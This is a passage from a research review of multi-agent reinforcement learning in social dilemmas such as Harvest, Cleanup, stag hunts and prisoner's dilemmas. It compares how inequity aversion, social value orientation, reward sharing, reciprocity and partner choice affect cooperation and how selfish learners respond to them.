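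A threshold below 100% requires b to be above 1, a level that Fehr and Schmidt found implausible for people. With the running totals, a smaller b can be enough, because an agent is penalized for a lead at every step until the lead fades. If b is 0.05 and totals shrink by 2% per step, a lead of one apple reduces a guilty agent's reward by 0.05 × 50 = 2.5 points altogether, so b can act like a coefficient well above 1.

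For envy, Hughes and colleagues assume that enforcers exist and that their fines fall mostly on defectors. The rewards become

cooperating: c − k(d − c)(1 − x)

defecting: d − K(d − c)(1 − x)

where k and K measure how much envy and fines hurt each type, and K is larger than k. Cooperating is now better when (K − k)(1 − x) is greater than 1. This is easiest to satisfy when nobody cooperates, and it fails when nearly everyone does. The incentives are those of Chicken, so restraint can start from zero without a critical mass, but the group is likely to settle with some members still defecting.

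The model does not explain how the first fines arise. Hughes and colleagues argue that policing can emerge in Harvest because agents there first learn to take too much, so an envious agent has someone to fine. They also think agents in Cleanup learn to cooperate early, so there are several cooperators, which are necessary for guilt to affect behavior.

### Linking actions to delayed costs

A reinforcement learner must work out which of its past actions caused a reward, which is known as the credit-assignment problem. An agent that strips a patch in Harvest gets its points immediately, but the resulting losses are spread over hundreds of steps and mixed up with the effects of four other players' actions. The agent may therefore never learn that restraint would benefit it, even when it would.

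Inequity aversion makes the penalty for selfish behavior arrive sooner. A guilty agent's reward falls as soon as it pulls ahead, and an envious enforcer has an incentive to fine an over-harvester while it is still over-harvesting. To test whether this timing matters, Hughes and colleagues delayed the guilt or envy part of the reward. Delayed guilt no longer improved returns in Cleanup, and delayed envy no longer produced effective policing in Harvest. An inequality penalty must therefore reach the agent soon after the action that caused it.

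A more recent paper, *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025), shows that selfish learners can reach a poor outcome that none of them has any incentive to maintain, because of poor credit assignment rather than selfishness. In its mushroom-picking game, a red mushroom gives 1 point to the player who eats it, and a green one gives 2 points split among all five players. Eating either kind makes more of that kind grow. Green mushrooms are the better choice even for a selfish player, because the others later eat more of them too and the player shares those points. Selfish learners that started in the full group never learned this and ate red mushrooms almost exclusively, while those that began alone and gained partners one at a time did learn it.

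### Is an envious enforcer prosocial?

An envious agent counts as a prosocial-reward agent here, but it gains nothing from other agents' success. Hughes and colleagues showed this with three small two-player games that contain no dilemma. In one, a player starts with twice as many apples as its partner, and the partner can press a button that destroys the first player's uncollected apples. Envious agents pressed it, although they got no apples for doing so. In another, a player holds all the apples and can press a button that hands the rest to its partner. Guilty agents pressed it, although they lost apples by doing so.

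The enforcer in Harvest therefore helps the group, although its reward isn't prosocial. Its fines help because the players who are ahead are usually the ones stripping the patches. If a player got ahead by harvesting sustainably, the same reward would favor fining that player too. Part of the benefit may not depend on whom the enforcer fines, since Hughes and colleagues note that players can protect the apples just by moving away from an enforcer.

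In the method of Tang, Kong and colleagues, each agent learns which of another agent's actions would most reduce its own reward, then punishes those actions in proportion to the harm. If punishment doesn't make the actions less frequent, the agent punishes less often. In a stag hunt with four agents, the group earned 19.0 points with this method, but almost nothing without the component that recognises harmful actions.

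### Groups in which everyone is inequity-averse

A single envious agent in Harvest can fine only selfish learners, but if every agent is averse to inequality, enforcers can also fine one another. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, trained seven such agents in Commons Harvest, a later version of the game with the same fines. Selfish learners earned a total of 211 points per episode, while inequity-averse agents averaged −1,935, with a 95% interval of ±4,576 over eight runs. That average and interval are almost exactly what would result if the agents earned about nothing in seven runs and lost some 15,500 points in the other, the equivalent of about 300 fines per episode. If that is what happened, the agents typically failed because they stopped eating, and heavy mutual fining was the exception.

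Their results for Cleanup with five agents were better, and the table also gives the return of the poorest agent.

| Reward | Group total | Poorest agent |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 248 | 5 |
| Inequity aversion | 964 | 96 |
| Inequity aversion with estimated payoffs and look-ahead | 1,353 | 252 |
| Own payoff plus a multiple of the others' average | 1,530 | 0 |

The second row uses the same kind of reward as Hughes and colleagues. Agents with a strong guilt penalty stopped eating altogether, because an agent that has just eaten an apple looks far ahead of one that is cleaning, even though the cleaner will soon have apples to eat. Mohamed and colleagues therefore had to use a weak penalty. In the third row, each agent estimates the others' payoffs from what it sees them do and adds a forecast of what they will earn next. The forecast makes cleaners look less far behind, and these groups shared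 both the apples and the cleaning almost equally. The advantage disappeared when agents could see only part of the map.

Some gains in Commons Harvest had nothing to do with concern for others. As a control, Mohamed and colleagues rescaled each agent's own reward and ignored everyone else's. This raised the group's total from 211 to 302, more than any version of inequity aversion they tried. An improvement over selfish learners is therefore weak evidence for a social preference unless the experiment includes such a control.

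An earlier paper, *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (Wei, Ogura and colleagues, 2022), found that inequity aversion helped pairs of agents little. In a hard version of Cleanup, where the cleaning beam failed half the time, inequity-averse pairs earned 0.14 points per step and selfish pairs earned 0.12. In Harvest, inequity-averse pairs earned 0.43 and selfish pairs earned 0.49, though with only one training run per method. In Cleanup, inequity aversion mostly led the free-rider to leave some apples for its partner, and the pair did not clean more. A reward that combined concern for the partner's future payoff with a preference for equality earned 0.31 in Cleanup, and both agents cleaned in nine runs out of ten.

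### Social value orientation in populations of 30

McKee and colleagues (2020) trained larger populations of 30 agents, repeatedly drawing groups of five to play together, so agents did not always have the same partners. Each agent had a target SVO angle between 0° (selfish) and 90° (altruistic). The games were Cleanup and HarvestPatch, a version of Harvest with separate patches of apples, each of which dies when an agent eats its last apple.

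In uniform populations, all 30 agents had the same angle. In mixed ones, McKee and colleagues drew the angles from a bell curve with a chosen mean and spread. The equality score runs from 0, when one agent earns everything, to 1, when all earn the same.

| Population | HarvestPatch return | HarvestPatch equality | Cleanup return | Cleanup equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 0° | 587.6 | 0.90 | −9.9 | 0.16 |
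| Uniform, 45° | 665.9 | 0.97 | 1.1 | 0.54 |
| Uniform, 90° | 1,552.7 | 0.29 | 563.8 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, mean 15° | 553.4 | 0.90 | −0.1 | 0.34 |
| Mixed, mean 30° | 658.7 | 0.94 | 2.0 | 0.40 |
| Mixed, mean 45° | 764.1 | 0.95 | 6.3 | 0.38 |
| Mixed, mean 60° | 860.9 | 0.91 | 318.5 | 0.64 |
| Mixed, mean 75° | 1,167.9 | 0.76 | 1,938.5 | 0.87 |

Returns in Cleanup stay near zero up to a mean social value orientation of 45° and then rise steeply. At 60°, the standard deviation across populations is 335, larger than the mean return, so only some populations had learned to keep the river clean.

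The reward formula helps explain why an SVO of 45° achieves so little. At that angle, the formula penalises inequality but gives the others' gains no value in themselves. An agent's reward favours the others earning more than it does only when its SVO is above 45°, and cleaning the river leads to that outcome. An SVO of 45° in this experiment is therefore much weaker than a prosociality weight of α = 0.5, with which every point the others earn adds to the agent's reward.

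#### Workers and takers

Groups of uniform altruists earned the most in HarvestPatch, but a small minority of their members collected nearly all of the reward. An agent with a target of 90° meets it when the others earn something and it earns nothing. All five members of a group can't do this at once, because at least one has to eat the apples. If all five earn the same, each is at 45° and misses its target by 45°, for a total of 225°. If one agent eats everything, the other four hit their target exactly and the eater misses by 90°, so the total is only 90°.

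Learning then tends to preserve the split. A worker already has the distribution its reward function favors. The taker doesn't, but the formula still counts its apples in full, and it can't improve the distribution by itself if no other agent will eat. McKee and colleagues describe the takers as carrying the "burden" of being selfish.

Specialists of this kind cause a problem in a population that keeps forming new groups. If six of the 30 agents were takers, about 30% of randomly drawn groups of five would contain none, and most of the apples would go to waste. The mixed populations with a mean of 75° avoided this problem in Cleanup, where they earned over three times as much as uniform altruists and shared their earnings far more evenly. In the one population examined closely for each game, both with a mean of 75°, agents with higher angles cleaned more in Cleanup and left more of the last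 apples in HarvestPatch. In Cleanup, they also went to the river earlier, while there were still apples to pick.

Other rewards that weight other agents heavily produce the same division. In Mohamed and colleagues' Cleanup groups, agents whose rewards took the others' average payoff into account split into eaters and cleaners, and the two poorest did 96% of the cleaning. Wei and colleagues found that in pairs, cleaning and rewards both became much less equal when each agent put 90% of the weight on its partner.

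#### Averages, not head counts

The jump in Cleanup shows how much concern the average agent needs when nearly everyone has a similar amount. The table does not show how many prosocial agents a population needs, because McKee and colleagues varied the mean and spread of the angles and never put a few altruists among selfish agents. The largest standard deviation was 11.3°. Even with that spread, a population with a mean of 45° would have only about one agent in eleven above 60°, and one with a mean of 75° would have practically no selfish members.

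The benefit of diversity is also hard to separate from the benefit of a particular average social value orientation. McKee and colleagues report a higher median return for mixed populations than for uniform ones in both games (27.8 against 15.8 in HarvestPatch, and 14.4 against 4.2 in Cleanup). But they trained no uniform populations at 60° or 75°, the mean orientations at which mixed populations did best. At 45°, the only mean at which they trained both kinds of population, diversity made little difference to the total return.

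### How much reward must everyone share?

In *SocialJax*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) rebuilt these games to run at least 50 times faster and repeated the SVO test with the same angle for every agent. They also tested reward exchange, in which each agent keeps a proportion s of its reward and divides the rest equally among the others. This is equivalent to giving the others' mean payoff a prosociality weight of α = 1 − s. The "ratio" in the table is how much an agent values a point earned by one other player, relative to a point of its own.

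| Reward, same for every agent | Clean Up return | Harvest: Open return |
|---|---|---|
| Target angle 0° | 0 | 80 |
| Target angle 45° | 51 | 68 |
| Target angle 67.5° | 1,060 | 238 |
| Target angle 90° | 1,411 | 255 |
| Selfish | 0 | 67 |
| Exchange, ratio 0.25 | 1,260 | 70 |
| Exchange, ratio 0.5 | 1,780 | 283 |
| Exchange, ratio 0.75 | 1,310 | 393 |
| Exchange, ratio 1 (all share equally) | 970 | 420 |

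The steep rise between 45° and 67.5° in Clean Up matches the earlier experiment, but groups of uniform altruists now do better than groups at any other angle. This is possibly because a fixed group can function with permanent workers and takers, whereas a group newly drawn from 30 agents may have the wrong mix of the two.

The choice of formula matters as much as the strength of concern. In Clean Up, agents that value another player's point at a quarter of their own (a ratio of 0.25) earn 1,260, while agents with a target angle of 45° earn 51. The same ratio has almost no effect in Harvest. Returns in Clean Up peak at a ratio of 0.5 and then fall. Guo and colleagues suggest that when agents share rewards equally, each finds it harder to tell which of its actions helped, and some become lazy and rely on the others' work.

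Willis and colleagues define a game's self-interest level as the largest proportion of its own reward that each agent can keep while cooperation remains everyone's preferred choice. It lies between 1/n, where all n agents share equally, and 1, where they share nothing. In a simple public-goods game, for example, each of n players can put $1 into a fund, which multiplies it by k and divides the result equally among them. If each player keeps a proportion s of their own reward and splits the rest equally among the others, contributing changes the contributor's reward after sharing by k/n − s dollars, so players contribute if s is below k/n. With seven players and a fund that doubles the money, the self-interest level is 2/7, or about 0.29.

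Video games have no such formula, so Willis and colleagues estimated the level by training. They started with one agent and added others until there were seven. With two to four selfish agents, Commons Harvest stayed productive. With five or more, it collapsed, because each agent bore a smaller share of the damage it caused. They then lowered s in stages, training the same agents for 9,000 episodes at each stage, and looked for the point where the group's return was no longer statistically worse than the best they had measured. Five runs gave the following average returns.

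| Proportion of own reward kept | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commons Harvest | 295 | 540 | 510 | 524 |
| Clean Up | 3,646 | 4,173 | 4,613 | 4,289 |

The self-interest level was 0.29 to 0.33 for Commons Harvest and 0.25 to 0.29 for Clean Up. At the lower ends of these ranges, an agent values its own point 2.5 times as much as another player's in Commons Harvest and twice as much in Clean Up, which is equivalent to an α of 0.71 and 0.75 respectively. Both exceed the maximum of 0.5 that Peysakhovich and Lerer recommend, but 0.5 means equal concern only in a pair. In a group of seven, an agent that counts everyone equally has an α of 0.86.

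The Clean Up estimate and the best ratio in *SocialJax* are both 0.5. The two studies differ on Harvest, where Guo and colleagues needed full sharing to get within 5% of the best return. They trained their agents on a different map, without the gradual training that Willis and colleagues used.

As in a stag hunt, the starting point mattered, and agents had to share more to get out of a selfish outcome than to avoid falling into one. Willis and colleagues also trained groups of agents that had learned the game alone and had never settled into selfish habits together. These groups learned to cooperate even when agents kept slightly more than the self-interest level, though more slowly.

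Cooperating agents did not necessarily work efficiently or divide the work equally. In a recorded Clean Up run, one agent cleaned full-time, ate no apples and received a share of what the others picked. In Commons Harvest, the seven cooperating agents together earned less than a single agent had earned alone. Willis and colleagues point out that, with equal sharing, all seven would have earned more if six of them had stayed in an empty corner.

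All of these agents shared at the same rate, so the seeded share was 100%. The self-interest level measures how strongly a whole group must care, and it can't be converted into a number of caring agents among selfish ones.

### A selfish agent among restrained ones

Both groups of researchers also drew Schelling diagrams of their games. They used agents trained with shared rewards as the cooperators and agents trained on their own rewards as the defectors, then had them play together in every combination.

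Guo and colleagues found that agents in Clean Up had an incentive to defect when others cooperated, which is known as greed. Apples grew only if at least three agents cooperated, and once enough did, a defector earned more than a cooperator. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025) reports the same incentive in groups of people. A selfish learner that joins a group of reliable cleaners does best by staying in the apple field.

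The results for Harvest conflict. In the open version that Guo and colleagues built, an agent did better by showing restraint if all the others did, as in a stag hunt. A lone defector stripped the patches and severely harmed everyone else. When walls divided the apples between two rooms, it took more than one defector to do that much damage. In the version that Willis and colleagues used, an agent always got more reward by defecting, however many others showed restraint.

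The two studies use different maps and different trained agents to represent cooperation. The cooperators in *SocialJax* learned with fully shared rewards, while those of Willis and colleagues kept as much self-interest as the game allowed. Each diagram also compares only two ways of playing, but a selfish learner can find a third, such as leaving the last apple in each patch while taking more than its share of the rest.

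## Experiments on how selfish learners respond: cooperation or exploitation

When every agent in a group is learning, it is hard to tell who has influenced whom. Madhushani and colleagues avoided this problem by training a selfish newcomer against frozen agents, which no longer learn. Any change in behaviour is therefore the newcomer's response to its partners.

### Frozen partners

The experiments use small video game versions of the stag hunt, Chicken and prisoner's dilemma, with the payoffs given earlier. Two players walk around a map collecting green tokens, which stand for cooperation, and red ones, which stand for defection. When one player fires a beam at the other, both receive the average payoff for their mix of tokens, so a player with three green tokens and one red one counts as cooperating with probability 3/4. An episode lasts at least 1,000 steps and can include several encounters,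 which gives a player time to find out what kind of partner it has.

The frozen partners had SVO angles of −15° (slightly competitive), 0°, 60° and 75° under the weighted-sum formula. As a control, Madhushani and colleagues trained another selfish newcomer against four selfish partners.

In the stag hunt, the four selfish partners all learned to defect, and the newcomer trained against them defected against everyone. The newcomer trained with varied partners tended to cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors. Telling partners apart helps in this game. If two of the four partners always cooperate and two always defect, a newcomer that treats them all alike averages 2 points whichever action it picks, while one that matches each partner averages 3.

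In Chicken, the newcomer trained with varied partners learned to defect against cooperators and cooperate with defectors. In the prisoner's dilemma, it learned to defect against everyone. In both games, it learned to exploit the most prosocial partners.

Madhushani and colleagues then tested the newcomers against ten kinds of unfamiliar partner. In each test, the best of the compared agents scores 1 and the worst scores 0. They also ran a five-player game about eating mushrooms, with incentives like those in Chicken.

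| Game | Trained with varied partners | Trained with selfish partners | Ordinary selfish agent | Trained on the test partners themselves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | 0.876 | 0.856 | 0.850 | 0.988 |
| Chicken | 0.696 | 0.745 | 0.723 | 0.958 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.738 | 0.777 | 0.754 | 1.000 |
| Mushrooms | 0.619 | 0.612 | 0.660 | 0.900 |

The advantage in the stag hunt is only 0.02, from three training runs. It disappeared when the newcomers also trained against earlier versions of their partners, and selfish partners then prepared them better in all four games. Madhushani and colleagues remark that cooperating with a defector carries no penalty in this stag hunt, but by their payoff table it earns 0 instead of 2. The newcomer trained with varied partners occasionally made this mistake, which probably reduced its advantage.

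In Chicken, that newcomer did well against steady cooperators by exploiting them. It did worse against partners that cooperated about 40% of the time, and most of the test partners leaned towards defecting. In the prisoner's dilemma, all the newcomers defected against all the test partners, and Madhushani and colleagues could not explain why their scores differed.

The prisoner's dilemma result arises because the frozen partners, unlike six of the ten test partners, did not react to what the newcomer did. One of those six plays tit-for-tat, which means copying the other player's previous move. The frozen partners had learned either to cooperate always or to defect always, and a selfish learner can only lose by cooperating with such partners.

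### Partners that answer back

Selfish learners can respond very differently to a prosocial partner that withdraws cooperation from defectors. In *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2021) simulated pairs of players who both learn while playing a repeated game. Each player has a separate probability of cooperating after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. A selfish learner tries small random changes to these probabilities and keeps those that raise its own payoff.

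In the main game, cooperating lowers the player's payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by 2, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Only about 6% of selfish pairs ended in mutual cooperation, and the great majority ended in mutual defection. McAvoy and colleagues then replaced one of the two selfish learners.

| Aim of the replaced learner | Typical outcome with a selfish partner |
|---|---|
| Raise the pair's total payoff | It cooperates unconditionally and the partner defects |
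| Reduce the difference between the two payoffs | Equal but low payoffs |
| Mix of its own payoff and equality | Much like two selfish learners |
| Mix of total payoff and equality | Mutual cooperation |

The learner in the first row has the same aim as an agent with α = 0.5, so equal concern for both players was not enough and led to the learner being exploited. The learner in the last row tries to raise the total payoff while the players' payoffs are nearly equal, and tries to close the gap once one opens.

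Suppose both players start by always defecting. Their payoffs are equal, so the learner with mixed aims begins to cooperate occasionally, which raises their combined payoff. If the partner takes advantage, the gap between their payoffs widens, and the learner then keeps only changes that narrow it, such as cooperating less after being exploited. Its cooperation soon depends on the partner's, and the selfish partner then earns more by cooperating too. In the simulations, pairs with one such learner almost always escaped mutual defection this way, whereas two selfish learners never did.

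This learner was less reliable in a stag hunt. Even two of them could get stuck at the safe outcome, although having at least one still raised both players' average payoffs. To escape, one player must be able to raise the pair's total payoff by switching alone. A lone act of cooperation adds 1 to the total in the prisoner's dilemma just described, but with the hunting-and-foraging payoffs, a lone hunter cuts it from 2 to −1, so a learner trying to raise the total keeps foraging.

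Zhou, Hong and Kao (2024), in *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents*, built reciprocity into the reward itself. Their "Reciprocators" receive their own payoff plus a bonus:

bonus = balance × effect of the current action on the partner's expected payoff

The balance is a running total of how much the partner has helped or harmed the Reciprocator, minus how much the Reciprocator has helped or harmed the partner. The Reciprocator is rewarded for helping the partner when the balance is positive and for harming the partner when it is negative. A Reciprocator counts as a prosocial-reward agent here because its reward depends on its partner's payoff, but like an envious agent it can gain from the partner's loss.

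In a repeated prisoner's dilemma where mutual cooperation gives each player −1 per round and mutual defection −2, two selfish learners averaged −1.98 each. A selfish learner paired with a Reciprocator averaged −1.06, and the Reciprocator −1.03, so the pair cooperated nearly all the time and neither exploited the other. Zhou and colleagues also tested a game in which agents collect coins of two colours, and an agent loses points when its partner takes a coin of its colour. The selfish learner came to favour its own colour, and both agents had positive net scores.

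Cooperation wavered somewhat when the agents learned from sampled games. The Reciprocator measures help against what it expects, so it stopped counting the selfish learner's behaviour as help once that behaviour became predictable. As the bonus faded, the Reciprocator's own payoff became its main incentive, and it began to defect. The selfish learner then defected more often, which revived the bonus and restored cooperation.

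A partner that can influence how a selfish learner learns can also lead it to a worse outcome. Zhou and colleagues included an older method, MFOS, which learns over many training runs how to influence its partner's learning. Against a selfish learner, MFOS earned −0.65 per round while the learner earned −1.88, so in this case MFOS exploited the selfish learner.

### Choosing partners

In a larger population, agents can also respond to defectors by avoiding them. In *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) trained 16 agents that all learned at the same time. In each of 30,000 episodes, every agent saw the others' last moves, chose a partner, and played one round of a prisoner's dilemma. Two cooperators each received a reward of 3, and two defectors each received 1. When a defector faced a cooperator, the defector received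 4 and the cooperator received 0.

There were nine types of agent: one selfish, four with prosocial aims, and four with the opposite aims. Each population had eight agents of one type and one of each of the others, so it had a single selfish learner unless selfish agents were the majority. The table shows results for the four populations with a prosocial majority, averaged over 20 runs.

| Majority type | Its reward | Cooperation in the whole population | Cooperation by the selfish agent |
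|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Sum of both players' payoffs | About 70% | Falls to about 10% |
| Kind | 5 for cooperating | About 70% | Mostly defects |
| Norm-following | −5 for defecting against an agent that last cooperated | About 60% | Mostly defects |
| Equality-seeking | 1 for equal payoffs, 0 if one player gets everything | Below 60% | Near 40% |

(The rewards of the kind and norm-following agents depend on actions instead of payoffs, so these agents are not prosocial-reward agents in the strict sense.)

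The utilitarian and kind populations cooperated most, but the selfish member of the utilitarian population learned to exploit the others. A utilitarian agent's cooperation raises the pair's total payoff by 2 whether its partner cooperates or defects, so it learns to cooperate with everyone. The selfish agent then earns 4 by defecting and 3 by cooperating.

Tennant and colleagues attribute the selfish agent's behaviour in the equality-seeking population to the majority, whose members also cooperated about 40% of the time. That rate can't be the whole explanation, because defecting earns more in a prisoner's dilemma however often partners cooperate. A likelier reason is that an equality-seeking agent scores 1 when it matches its partner's choice and 0 otherwise. It sees the partner's last move before choosing, so if partners tend to repeat their moves, its best policy is to copy that move.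 A selfish agent that has just cooperated would then be more likely to meet cooperation in its next game.

Copying does not lead an equality-seeking agent to prefer either mutual cooperation or mutual defection, and these agents reached equal payoffs about as often through one as through the other. As a result, the equality-seeking majority cooperated less than the other three majorities, even though it got the most cooperation from a selfish agent.

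#### Why norm-followers chose defectors

The norm-following agents learned to cooperate almost all the time, and then mostly chose the most antisocial agents as partners. This follows from their reward, which is −5 points for defecting against an agent that last cooperated and 0 in every other case. All the agents acted at random in 5% of games, and half of those random actions were defections. A norm-follower that meant to cooperate would therefore lose an average of about 0.125 points per game by choosing a cooperator, and nothing by choosing a defector.

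The reward also gave them no reason to defect in return, since both actions earned a reward of 0 against a defector. Two antisocial types benefited most, one rewarded for lowering the pair's total payoff and one rewarded for defecting. Both earned especially high game payoffs in the norm-following population, because half of its members sought them out and cooperated with them.

Across all the populations, selfish and antisocial agents generally earned more from the game than prosocial ones. Norm-followers earned the least, although they did well by the measure they were trained on. Even in the population where selfish agents were the majority, most other types picked them as partners about as often as they picked anyone else. Partner choice deters defection only if the agents choosing aim to avoid defectors, and many of these agents did not.

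#### When leaving a defector is enough

Partner choice works better when it follows a dependable rule. *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (Russell, Leung and Turrini, 2026) analyses large populations of selfish policy-gradient learners under four such rules: partners always stay together, always separate, stay together only if both cooperated, or stay together only if both defected. In the paper's prisoner's dilemma, an agent gains b if its partner cooperates and c if the agent itself defects.

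If partners always stay or always separate, they prove that average learning leads the population to pure defection. Under either of the other two rules, an agent's incentive to cooperate in an episode of two rounds is

b × V − 2c

where V is the variance of cooperation rates across the population. The term 2c is the cost of cooperating in both rounds. The other term is the value of ending up with a better partner. Suppose pairs stay together only after mutual cooperation. An agent that cooperates first keeps its partner if the partner also cooperated, and such a partner is more likely than average to be a regular cooperator. An agent that defects gets a new partner at random. If everyone cooperates at the same rate, the old partner is no better than a new one, V is zero, and cooperating brings no benefit.

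Separating all pairs except those in which both defected gives exactly the same incentive. Cooperating is then a way to escape from a defector.

According to the formula, fixed cooperators can make cooperation worthwhile in the prisoner's dilemma, which they can't do when agents meet at random. If a share s of the population always cooperates and almost everyone else defects, V is about s(1 − s). With b equal to 10c, cooperating is better than defecting when s is between 28% and 72%. Below that range a cooperator is too unlikely to find another one, and above it a defector that loses its partner will probably meet another cooperator. V is at most 1/4, so in a two-round episode b must be more than 8c for cooperating to be better at any value of s. (Russell and colleagues give the looser condition of 4c.) Longer episodes lower this requirement, because agents keep good partners for longer.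 Even then, their theorem guarantees only a shift towards cooperation, and the population never becomes fully cooperative.

Reputation can serve the same purpose when agents don't choose their partners. In *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning* (2021), agents carry labels based on their past behaviour, and a population can fail to cooperate because its members never settle on what the labels mean. When the benefit of cooperation was five times its cost, making 5% of the population fixed agents was enough for at least 90% cooperation. However, the learners were not purely selfish, because part of their reward came from how well their strategy would do against itself, much like the motive of Alger and Weibull's moralists. The 5% figure depends on giving that part a fairly strong weight of 0.6.

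### Learning to reciprocate from random preferences

Agents can learn reciprocity without designers writing it into the reward. In *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, Baker (2020) trained agents that cared about one another to varying degrees. Each episode began by dividing the agents into random groups and giving each agent a random weight on its group members' payoffs. Each agent received these weights with random errors added, along with information about how large its own errors might be.

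An agent that is unsure whether its partner shares its interests has to judge from the partner's actions. Baker expected that training agents under this uncertainty would teach them to react to one another, and it did. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the trained agents cooperated with each other and defected more often against a partner that always defected than against one that always cooperated.

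Baker ran these tests with reward sharing switched off and gave the agents that information, so only their own payoffs counted. The agents still cooperated, while agents trained selfishly from the start defected. With two agents, about half of the training episodes also had no sharing. The cooperation therefore came from a habit of responding to the partner, learned in the training episodes with shared rewards, and not from a stake in the partner's payoff during the test.

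The details of the uncertainty mattered a great deal:

| Change to the training | Result in the repeated prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|
| Equal sharing within groups and no uncertainty | Agents never learned to reciprocate |
| All agents see the same errors | Agents always defected |
| Agents see different errors of the same typical size | Agents cooperated, but often with persistent defectors too |
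| Agents see different errors of different typical sizes | Agents cooperated and punished defectors |

Equal sharing, the reward that α = 0.5 gives to a pair, is the most familiar form of prosocial training, and it didn't produce reciprocity here. Letting agents sometimes play against older versions of themselves, which behaved differently from the current ones, also helped.

When three agents took turns to play, some learned, imperfectly, to judge a stranger by how it had treated others. In one test, even in the best runs, agents favoured a cooperative acquaintance over a known defector by at most about 60 percentage points.

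Baker's method also worked in a game that resembles a stag hunt. In each round, each of five agents picks a partner or sits out. Two agents that pick each other get 2 points each, an agent whose choice isn't returned loses 2, and the agent it picked gains 1. With only two players, this is a stag hunt with p* = 2/3. Selfish learners never formed a pair and earned nothing, while agents trained with random preferences formed pairs that mostly lasted the whole episode. Agents trained with random preferences also reached cooperative outcomes in Harvest and Cleanup, where uncertainty didn't matter.

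Forming a team can harm those left out. In a survival game with three agents and only enough food for two, a single agent suffered up to 90% of the deaths in an episode because the other two teamed up to keep it away from the food.

These tests paired the trained agents with one another or with fixed policies, so they don't directly show how a selfish learner would respond. Baker cites older findings that a reinforcement learner trained against tit-for-tat learns to cooperate, at least until the last round if it knows when the game will end.

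### Selfish learners with different learning speeds

Some populations can learn to reciprocate without altered rewards. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (Wolfe and Plotkin, 2026) simulates 2,500 purely selfish agents, each playing repeated prisoner's dilemmas against the whole population. Each agent has one probability of cooperating after its partner cooperates and another after its partner defects. At every step, all the agents adjust both probabilities in the direction that would most increase their own payoff.

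When all the agents learned at the same speed, they ended up always defecting. When some learned up to 39 times as fast as others, with the same average speed, the population settled on generous tit-for-tat, in which agents almost always return cooperation and forgive about half of all defections. This strategy earns them nearly as much as constant cooperation would.

To see why, let r be the amount by which a partner is more likely to cooperate after the agent cooperates than after it defects. Cooperating costs the agent c and brings back b × r, because it makes the partner more likely to cooperate. Cooperating more therefore raises the agent's payoff if r is above c/b, which was 1/2 in most of the simulations. The agents started with random strategies, and only about one in eight of these had an r that high. Defecting therefore earned more on average, and all the agents began to cooperate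 less.

The fast learners soon stopped forgiving defections and returning cooperation, while the slow learners had hardly changed. Surrounded by defectors, the slow learners could then raise their payoffs mainly by forgiving less, so they stopped forgiving but kept returning cooperation. Agents earned more by cooperating with these strict reciprocators than by defecting, so the fast learners gradually went back to returning cooperation. When all agents learned at the same speed, too few still returned cooperation at this stage for that to happen. Wolfe and Plotkin confirmed that the outcome was largely settled by this point. The mixed population still reached cooperation when all its agents were given the same low speed from then on, and the uniform population still failed to reach it when its agents were given different speeds.

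The slow learners had much the same effect as seeded agents, although they cared only about their own payoffs. The equations also suggest that unconditional cooperators would be poor seeds in this population. Their r is zero because they cooperate whatever happens, so they push selfish learners to stop returning cooperation. Unconditional defectors mainly push selfish learners to stop forgiving.

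Different learning speeds also made cooperation more durable. Wolfe and Plotkin disturbed populations that had reached generous tit-for-tat. The population recovered in all 500 simulations with different speeds and in none of the 500 with equal speeds. In populations of 1,000, the benefit of cooperation and the spread of speeds almost completely determined the outcome, while populations of ten were much less predictable. Small random errors in learning had a similar effect to different speeds in a large population, but a pair of learners with such errors still ended in defection.

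The result requires some reciprocators at the start, because slow learning can preserve them but not create them. A newly created neural network usually acts at random regardless of what its partner did, so its r is close to zero, and a population of such agents may have no reciprocators to preserve. Still, an experimenter who adds prosocial agents that happen to learn at a different speed could mistake the effect of learning speed for an effect of their rewards.

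### How responsive a partner must be

The same quantity r helps to explain the different responses in these experiments. Suppose a partner always returns cooperation, the game is long, and a selfish learner considers defecting once. It gains T − R immediately. In the next round, the partner is less likely to cooperate by r, which costs the learner r × (R − S). Cooperating is the better choice if

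r > (T − R) / (R − S)

The same ratio determines how altruistic two players must be for mutual cooperation to be stable, so a partner's reactions can substitute for the altruism the learner lacks.

| Game | Smallest r that makes steady cooperation pay |
|---|---|
| Stag hunt of Madhushani and colleagues | None needed |
| Prisoner's dilemma of Tennant and colleagues | 0.33 |
| Prisoner's dilemmas of McAvoy and colleagues, Baker, and Wolfe and Plotkin | 0.5 |
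| Prisoner's dilemma of Madhushani and colleagues | 0.67 |
| Chicken of Madhushani and colleagues | 2, which is impossible |

In the stag hunt, a selfish learner cooperates with a dependable cooperator, even one that never reacts to the learner's actions. In the prisoner's dilemmas, it cooperates only with a partner that is sufficiently likely to retaliate. In this version of Chicken, even strict tit-for-tat fails to secure steady cooperation, because both players get a higher payoff by taking turns exploiting each other.

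Partner choice works in the same way but more weakly. Under the rule that keeps only cooperating pairs together, cooperating now raises the chance of facing a cooperator in the next round by V, which is at most 0.25. Cooperating with a tit-for-tat partner raises it by 1. Partner choice therefore needs larger benefits or longer relationships to have the same effect. It can also favour defectors if the agents choosing partners have rewards like those of the norm-followers.

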